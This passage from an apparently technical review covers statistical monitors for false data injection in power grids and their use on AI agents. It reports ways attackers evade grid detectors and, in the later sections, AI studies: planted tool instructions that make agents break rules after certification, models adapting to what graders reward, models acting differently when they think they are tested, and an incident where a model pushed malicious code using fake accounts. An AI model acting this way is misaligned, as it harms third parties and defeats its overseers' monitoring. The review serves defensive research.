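These scores are little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who stays on the manifold. False data of the form Hc satisfies every loop condition, so it would leave the detector's score unchanged. Li and colleagues' own attack instead pushes the readings further in the direction of the autoencoder's error, which is roughly perpendicular to the manifold. A perpendicular change goes into the residual in full, and only a change along the manifold leaves it unchanged, contrary to their argument that the attack preserves the residual. In the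 triangle, their attack would increase w, which is the quantity a loop detector measures. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

### Learning what the physics forbids

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, from the same team, uses largely the same idea without the list of loops. Its detector first divides each set of readings by its overall size and subtracts the average. Both steps keep the readings on the flat surface of the DC model, whereas the common practice of rescaling every meter separately tilts that surface. The detector then splits past readings into the main patterns of variation, as many as the grid has states, and a remainder. The remainder approximates the directions that are physically impossible, and the detector measures how much of each new set of readings falls there.

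The paper also estimates how much data a learned attacker needs. An attacker who learns the manifold from a noisy record gets its direction slightly wrong, so part of the false data lies off the manifold, and that part grows in proportion to the size of the false data. The error in direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length. To keep the off-manifold part below the operator's noise, an attacker who wants to make the false data ten times larger needs a record about a hundred times longer.

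In simulations on systems of 14 to 118 buses, the false data shifted the estimated states by more than 5 per cent. The detector reliably found the attack period with noise up to about 0.01 units, a typical level for phasor measurement units. With noise of 0.08 units or more, an attacker could cause a 5 per cent error undetected. Missing readings affected detection less on larger grids. The F1 score fell by less than 0.2 with up to 5 readings missing on the 14-bus system and up to 134 on the 118-bus system.

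As with the loops, false data exactly on the manifold should contribute nothing to the remainder. The detector may still catch some of it, because it learns the remainder from data and can mistake a direction in which the grid's readings rarely vary for one in which they cannot vary. The paper assumes, as a worst case, an attacker with plenty of past readings, but that attacker does not adjust to the detector.

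Both detectors also set their thresholds in a way that gives up control of α. They assume that the scores in a window form a normal group and an attacked group, and place the threshold where the split fits best. Even in a window without an attack, the method divides the scores in two, so it flags some honest readings. The attacker's readings also affect the threshold. In the null-space tests with little noise, it settled at a level that depended on the attack. It varied between runs by only about 2 per cent on the 14-bus system and less than 1 per cent on the 118-bus system, but these runs kept the share of attacked readings fixed. An operator could avoid the problem by setting the threshold at a quantile of honest scores.

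### Readings with too little noise

The noise-deficiency detector in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* flags readings that fit the grid too well. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to produce the average reading for each situation, which contains little of the meters' unpredictable noise. When such a network's output replaces the genuine readings, J falls far below its normal range, and a test that raises an alarm only for large values of J misses the attack.

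The remedy is a two-sided test that raises an alarm when J is below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th percentile of attack-free values. The percentiles came from 1,200 attack-free samples per system, and the AC simulations had 1 per cent Gaussian noise.

| | 14-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 41 | 356 |
| Median J, honest readings | 40.2 | 354.7 |
| Median J, three learned attacks | 1.9 to 10.0 | 8.0 to 16.0 |
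| Caught by the ordinary chi-squared test | 1–5% | 2–5% |
| Caught by the two-sided test | 89–93% | 99% |
| False alarms of the two-sided test | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Outlier detectors trained on the full list of residuals did no better than the ordinary test, catching at most 6 per cent of the attacks. They flag readings far from the normal data, and the attacked readings lay too close to its centre.

Stopping the network's training early, while its errors still made up for the missing noise, did not work for the attacker on the 14-bus system. Whenever the ordinary test caught 6 per cent of the attacks or fewer, the two-sided test caught at least 73 per cent. The type of noise mattered more, and the two-sided test's detection rate fell to between 70 and 88 per cent when the noise was heavy-tailed, uniform or correlated. A classifier trained on 100 honest and 100 attacked residuals still caught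 about 99 per cent of attacks, but its false-alarm rate was between 6 and 10 per cent.

The study leaves out attackers who adapt to the test, most obviously by adding artificial noise. The larger the grid, the more closely the attacker must match the real noise. If the noise is 10 per cent too small, a two-sided test with 41 degrees of freedom raises an alarm at only about 13 per cent of checks, while one with 356 does so at about 79 per cent. If the noise is only 2 per cent too small, the larger grid's alarm rate drops to about 8 per cent, close to the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Meter accuracy is not very secret, and an attacker with a long record of measurements can estimate it.

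Attackers who change genuine readings instead of replacing them don't need to add artificial noise, because the changed readings keep the meters' own noise. The Hc attack and the attack Xiao and Weng studied both work this way. To the extent that such false data stays on the manifold, both tails of J's distribution are the same as without an attack, so a lower limit on J catches no more of it than an upper limit.

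## The same alarms on AI agents

Researchers now run CUSUM and related tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and on AI agents. These agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as search engines or databases. An agent can go wrong at any step, much as a meter can fail at any check, and the operator wants an alarm soon afterwards without too many false alarms.

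Four recent studies try to detect failures that involve no attacker. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tries to detect when an agent starts repeating itself, piling up tool errors or drifting from its goal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tries to find where in an answer a model begins to make things up. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tests whether an alarm can reveal that a model has lost track of a long conversation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) stops runs that are heading for a wrong answer.

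| Study | Quantity the test follows | Data behind the threshold | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Error in predicting the agent's next step | Highest total in each healthy run | 5% of healthy runs |
| Itkin | A network's log-odds that the current token (a word or part of one) is made up | Answers with nothing made up | One per 100 tokens |
| Şenol | Average quality of the last 20 replies | Conversations whose questions get no harder | 5% of conversations |
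| Sadhuka and colleagues | Scores that a second model gives the run after each step | Highest test value in each successful run | Any chosen share of successful runs |

CUSUM can also detect changes that aren't failures. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses Page's recursion to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident.

### Building a test without a residual

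Dubey fits a small network to healthy runs and uses it to predict each step from the steps before. The prediction errors replace J in the CUSUM of Murguia and Ruths. The test keeps separate sums for the agent's text, its uncertainty about its own words and its actions, and raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses the threshold. Keeping the sums separate stops noise in one group from hiding a change in another, as separate CUSUMs do for small groups of sensors in a large grid. In Dubey's simulations, separating the sums improved detection more than the choice of prediction network did.

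Itkin tracks 33 measurements per token, and no formula gives f₀ and f₁ for them. A CUSUM that assumed Gaussian distributions took about 41 tokens to react. Itkin instead trained a network on answers in which people had marked the made-up passages, and summed the network's log-odds in place of ln(f₁/f₀).

Sadhuka and colleagues use labelled runs to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, it would average 1 in successful runs and exceed 1/α in at most a fraction α of them, by the argument that justified h = ln T. Because the ratio is an estimate, they set the threshold from the highest value it reaches in each of a set of successful runs. The method needs 59 successful runs to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. Umsonst and colleagues needed 2,180 samples because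 they also required the rate to be at least 4 per cent.

### How well the tests catch ordinary failures

Dubey recorded 2,823 runs with several models and agent frameworks, and deliberately caused failures in many of them. Depending on the collection of runs, the monitor caught between 48 and 100 per cent of agents that had started repeating themselves. It caught at most 20 per cent of agents that had received the wrong document. An agent that reads the wrong document and carries on as usual barely changes the measurements.

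Itkin compared the measured delays with Lorden's lower limit. The estimated divergence D is about 3.5 per token, so with T = 100 the limit (ln T)/D is 1.3 tokens. The learned CUSUM took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24 per cent of the onsets. Itkin writes that every detector caught less than a third, although in the results a classifier that judges each token separately caught 40 per cent, with a delay of 17.9 tokens. An average answer has about 120 tokens, so at T = 100 the monitor would raise about one false alarm per accurate answer. Limiting false alarms to one accurate answer in a hundred would take a T of about 12,000. Lorden's limit would then be only 2.7 tokens, but the real detectors would miss even more onsets.

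Much of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens comes from reducing 33 measurements to one number. The network's log-odds keep only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of divergence, and this loss alone lengthens the delay to 5.9 tokens. A CUSUM on J is slower for a similar reason.

Şenol's conversations lasted 100 turns. In each turn the user reported an event, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question whose answer depended on everything reported so far. All three models' accuracy fell from about 60 to about 10 per cent within about 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder. For the one model with complete data, repeated replies to the same question became more alike as accuracy fell, and their logical coherence hardly changed. CUSUM and four other detectors, applied to quality scores other than accuracy, caught at most 11 per cent of the scheduled changes in difficulty.

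A single conversation also provides too little evidence to detect a small drop in accuracy. In simulations that tracked accuracy directly, a detector had an 80 per cent chance of catching a drop within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by at least about 50 percentage points. When the detector pooled 18 conversations, a drop of 10 points was enough. A company that runs thousands of conversations at once could therefore detect a general decline too small to detect in any one of them.

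Sadhuka and colleagues tested their method on six sets of problems. On one set of questions, with α set to 40 per cent, it stopped 78 per cent of the failing runs and 31 per cent of the successful ones. An alarm on the second model's raw scores stopped 84 per cent of the failing runs but 60 per cent of the successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the method kept 86 per cent of the agent's accuracy while using 84 per cent of the computation. These false-alarm rates may be acceptable where an alarm only ends a cheap run and nearly half of all runs fail. Attacks on a power grid are much rarer than failed runs, so at such rates nearly all alarms would be false, as with the J test.

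### Where the grid's premises fail

Accurate grid readings must satisfy m − n redundant conditions, but no physical law ties an agent's words to the facts. Asking a model the same question several times does not create redundancy, because every reply starts from the same mistaken conversation. The replies then agree with one another but describe the wrong state, as false data of the form Hc does. A correct summary of the current state, kept by a separate program, serves the same purpose as a set of protected meters. Şenol found that sending the model such a summary raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

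Some tasks do have redundancy. Dubey's agents had to add up figures returned by their tools, so a short program could recompute the total. This check caught 60 per cent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54 per cent and raised 11. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required call, raised the share of failures caught to 96 per cent.

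The null distribution is also less stable for agents. In the DC model one threshold works at any load, but an agent's score depends on the task, the tools and the model version. When Dubey moved a monitor from one model to another on the same tasks, it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked them correctly 89 per cent of the time. On runs collected by other researchers, the monitor still ranked failed runs fairly well, but with the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms it caught only 4.8 per cent of the failures, no more than random alarms would.

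A threshold that adjusts itself doesn't solve this if it treats real alarms like false ones. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses a CUSUM with such a threshold on groups of simulated learning agents. The threshold h rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each check without one, until alarms occur at a rate of α. If a lasting attack adds 1 to S at every check, alarms come about every h checks, and with α at 5 per cent h climbs towards 20. The alarm rate is then 5 per cent, as it was before the attack. The paper assumes that attackers know the thresholds and may trigger false alarms on purpose, which would raise h before the real attack begins.

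Successive steps of a run depend on each other far more than meter errors usually do. In Itkin's data, the log-odds of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, but formulas for independent data predicted 5.9 and the standard correction for dependence predicted about 126. Dubey and Sadhuka and colleagues avoid this problem by taking only the highest value from each run, so only the runs have to be independent. The false-alarm rate then applies to whole runs, and a run that lasts a day supplies only one sample.

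In a stable physical process, errors fade, so η or b can limit the long-run damage. The harm an agent does has no such limit. A score just below the threshold could accompany a harmless step or the deletion of a database, and normal behaviour afterwards does not restore the data. In the runs that Dubey plots, the alarm comes one step after the failure begins, which is early enough to correct a sum but too late to recall an e-mail. Operators can make some harm reversible. When Dubey returned failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, 45 per cent succeeded, compared with 16 per cent after a plain retry.

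### When the score becomes a target

J measures a physical mismatch in units of meter noise. An agent's score is often assigned by another model, and its link to harm can be weak. Dubey tested one such judge model, which detected all 21 cases of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18 per cent of cases where the agent had received corrupted content.

If developers used the score in training, by penalising runs that raise alarms, training would lower the score whether or not it reduced the harm, and a long period without alarms would no longer be reassuring. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents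 implied that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, and the other's implied that it rewarded honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader, though they did not test one. Their result suggests that such a model could adapt to an alarm much as an informed attacker does, without being told the threshold. Keeping the alarm's score out of training reduces the risk, but the model may still act on beliefs about monitors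 picked up elsewhere.

### Measures that still apply

The mean time between false alarms is as useful for agents as for grids, because it puts different monitors on the same scale. Itkin's setting is one false alarm per 100 tokens, or 1 per cent of tokens. Allowing false alarms in 5 per cent of runs, with runs of 120 tokens, would mean one false alarm per 2,400 tokens, which is 24 times stricter even though the percentage is higher.

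Attack impact remains the right measure against an adversary, because an adversary would not choose the failures in these studies' data. The defender should also assume that the attacker knows the test, since Dubey has published code, as have Sadhuka and colleagues. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses monitoring with a limit on the harm done before the alarm, against an attacker who can watch the test statistic.

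### Why passing a test guarantees little

Singh first considers an evaluator who counts harmful events, certifies the system once its record is good enough and then stops looking. The attacker, who can alter what the agent reads, does nothing until the certificate arrives. Up to that point the evidence has the same distribution as for a clean system, so a stricter test cannot reveal the attacker. Suppose a clean system passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and the attack raises the rate of harmful events from p to v. Over H further runs that nobody inspects, the expected number of additional events is at least

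H(v − p)(1 − γ).

With p = 0.225, v = 0.9, H = 40 and a 95 per cent chance of passing, that is about 26 events.

Singh tested this with agents in a simulated bank, where the attacker planted instructions in the data that the tools returned. After certification, the agents broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 without it. In another experiment, a language model acted as the attacker and received only an unreliable hint before each task about whether testing was still under way. On average, it estimated the chance that testing was over at 7 per cent during the test and 74 per cent afterwards, and it timed its attacks accordingly.

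### A monitor that limits the harm

The remedy is to keep counting after certification. Let p₀ be the highest rate of harmful events that the operator accepts as normal, and K the number of such events in the first t runs. Singh's monitor calculates

M = (1/H) Σⱼ (rⱼ/p₀)ᴷ ((1 − rⱼ)/(1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ,

where r₁ to r_H are evenly spaced rates between p₀ and 1. Each term is the likelihood ratio for one possible attack rate, so the monitor does not have to guess which rate the attacker will choose. When M reaches 1/α, the operator stops the system for good.

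If a clean system's event rate never exceeds p₀, each factor in these products averages at most 1. M then behaves like the products in Lorden's argument, so the chance of any false alarm in H runs is at most α.

The limit on harm follows from the absence of an alarm. While M is below 1/α, each of the H terms in the sum is below H/α. The term whose rate is closest to the observed rate K/t is roughly e^(2(K − p₀t)²/t) or more, so K cannot be far above p₀t. Singh proves that for H of at least 8, whatever the attacker does,

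K − p₀t ≤ √(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1,

where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀) is a correction term and the 1 allows for the event that sets off the alarm. With p₀ = 0.225 and α = 5 per cent, the attacker can cause at most about 22 events above the accepted rate in 100 runs and about 257 in 10,000. A horizon a hundred times longer allows only about twelve times as many. As in the grid, the false-alarm limit enters only through a logarithm.

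A monitor that averages over many attack rates is harder to exploit than one designed for a single rate. If a monitor is designed for a rate of 0.88, its total rises after a run with an event and falls after a run without one, and these changes cancel on average at a rate of about 0.58. An attacker who stays just below that rate causes about 0.35 additional events per run for as long as the system operates. This is why Singh's worst case for the single-rate monitor is 35.2 additional events in 100 runs, compared with 13.7 for the averaged monitor. A CUSUM designed for too large a shift has the same weakness.

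Singh also ran the monitor against an attacker who knew its rule and saw M as it changed. Over 24 planned tasks, the monitor reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81. It stopped 45 of the 48 attacked systems, and on average only about 12 of the 24 tasks ran. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, 12 tasks would have produced about 6 violations, so most of the improvement came from stopping the work. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent.

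### What the limit depends on

The limit applies only to events in excess of p₀, so an attacker can exploit any gap between p₀ and the true clean rate. In one of the bank experiments, Singh set p₀ at 16.8 per cent, the upper confidence limit after 20 clean runs with no violations. If the true rate is close to zero, an attacker can cause about 1,680 violations in 10,000 tasks without exceeding p₀, far more than the 260 or so that the square-root term allows. With 200 clean runs and no violations, p₀ could be about 1.8 per cent, which would allow about 180. Operators therefore gain more from collecting more clean runs than from improving the test statistic.

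Singh also assumes that the records of harmful events are accurate. If the scoring program catches only half of these events, an attacker can keep the recorded rate at p₀ while the true rate is twice as high, and the number of excess harmful events grows in proportion to the number of runs. An attacker who can change the records is like one who falsifies meter readings, except that the false entries can't be checked against physical laws.

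The system also has to stay off after an alarm, because an operator who investigates, finds nothing and restarts the monitor from M = 1 gives the attacker a new allowance. Control rooms routinely restart their detectors because most alarms are false. The monitor also counts events regardless of severity, so the theft of a customer database counts as much as one improper payment. The square-root limit is therefore useful against frequent, moderate harm but offers little protection against a single disaster.

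### Do thresholds from tests hold in deployment?

p₀ and every threshold based on past scores come from observed runs, often in tests. Suppose honest scores in tests follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 1.64, for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If scores in real use are half a standard deviation higher, the rate rises to about 13 per cent. If they are half a standard deviation lower, it falls to 1.6 per cent and the detector misses more. A model that detects tests and behaves differently in them could shift the scores in either direction.

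AI models are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from the AI company Anthropic, which suggest that its model Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

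The direction can be surprising. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of an earlier model, Mythos 5, on a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports out-of-scope actions in 9 of 43 runs and notes that AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

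Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Believing that it was in a test therefore did not make the model more careful, and an operator cannot assume that models behave at their best in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might accept the claim that the target is simulated.

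Newer models behaved better in these experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness is the cause, a p₀ or a threshold based on those runs would be wrong for real use, and more test runs of the same kind would not correct it.

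According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the original incident was discovered when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. A model's explanation of its actions does not change how much data leaves a network, so a traffic measurement is more like a meter reading than a score of the model's words is.
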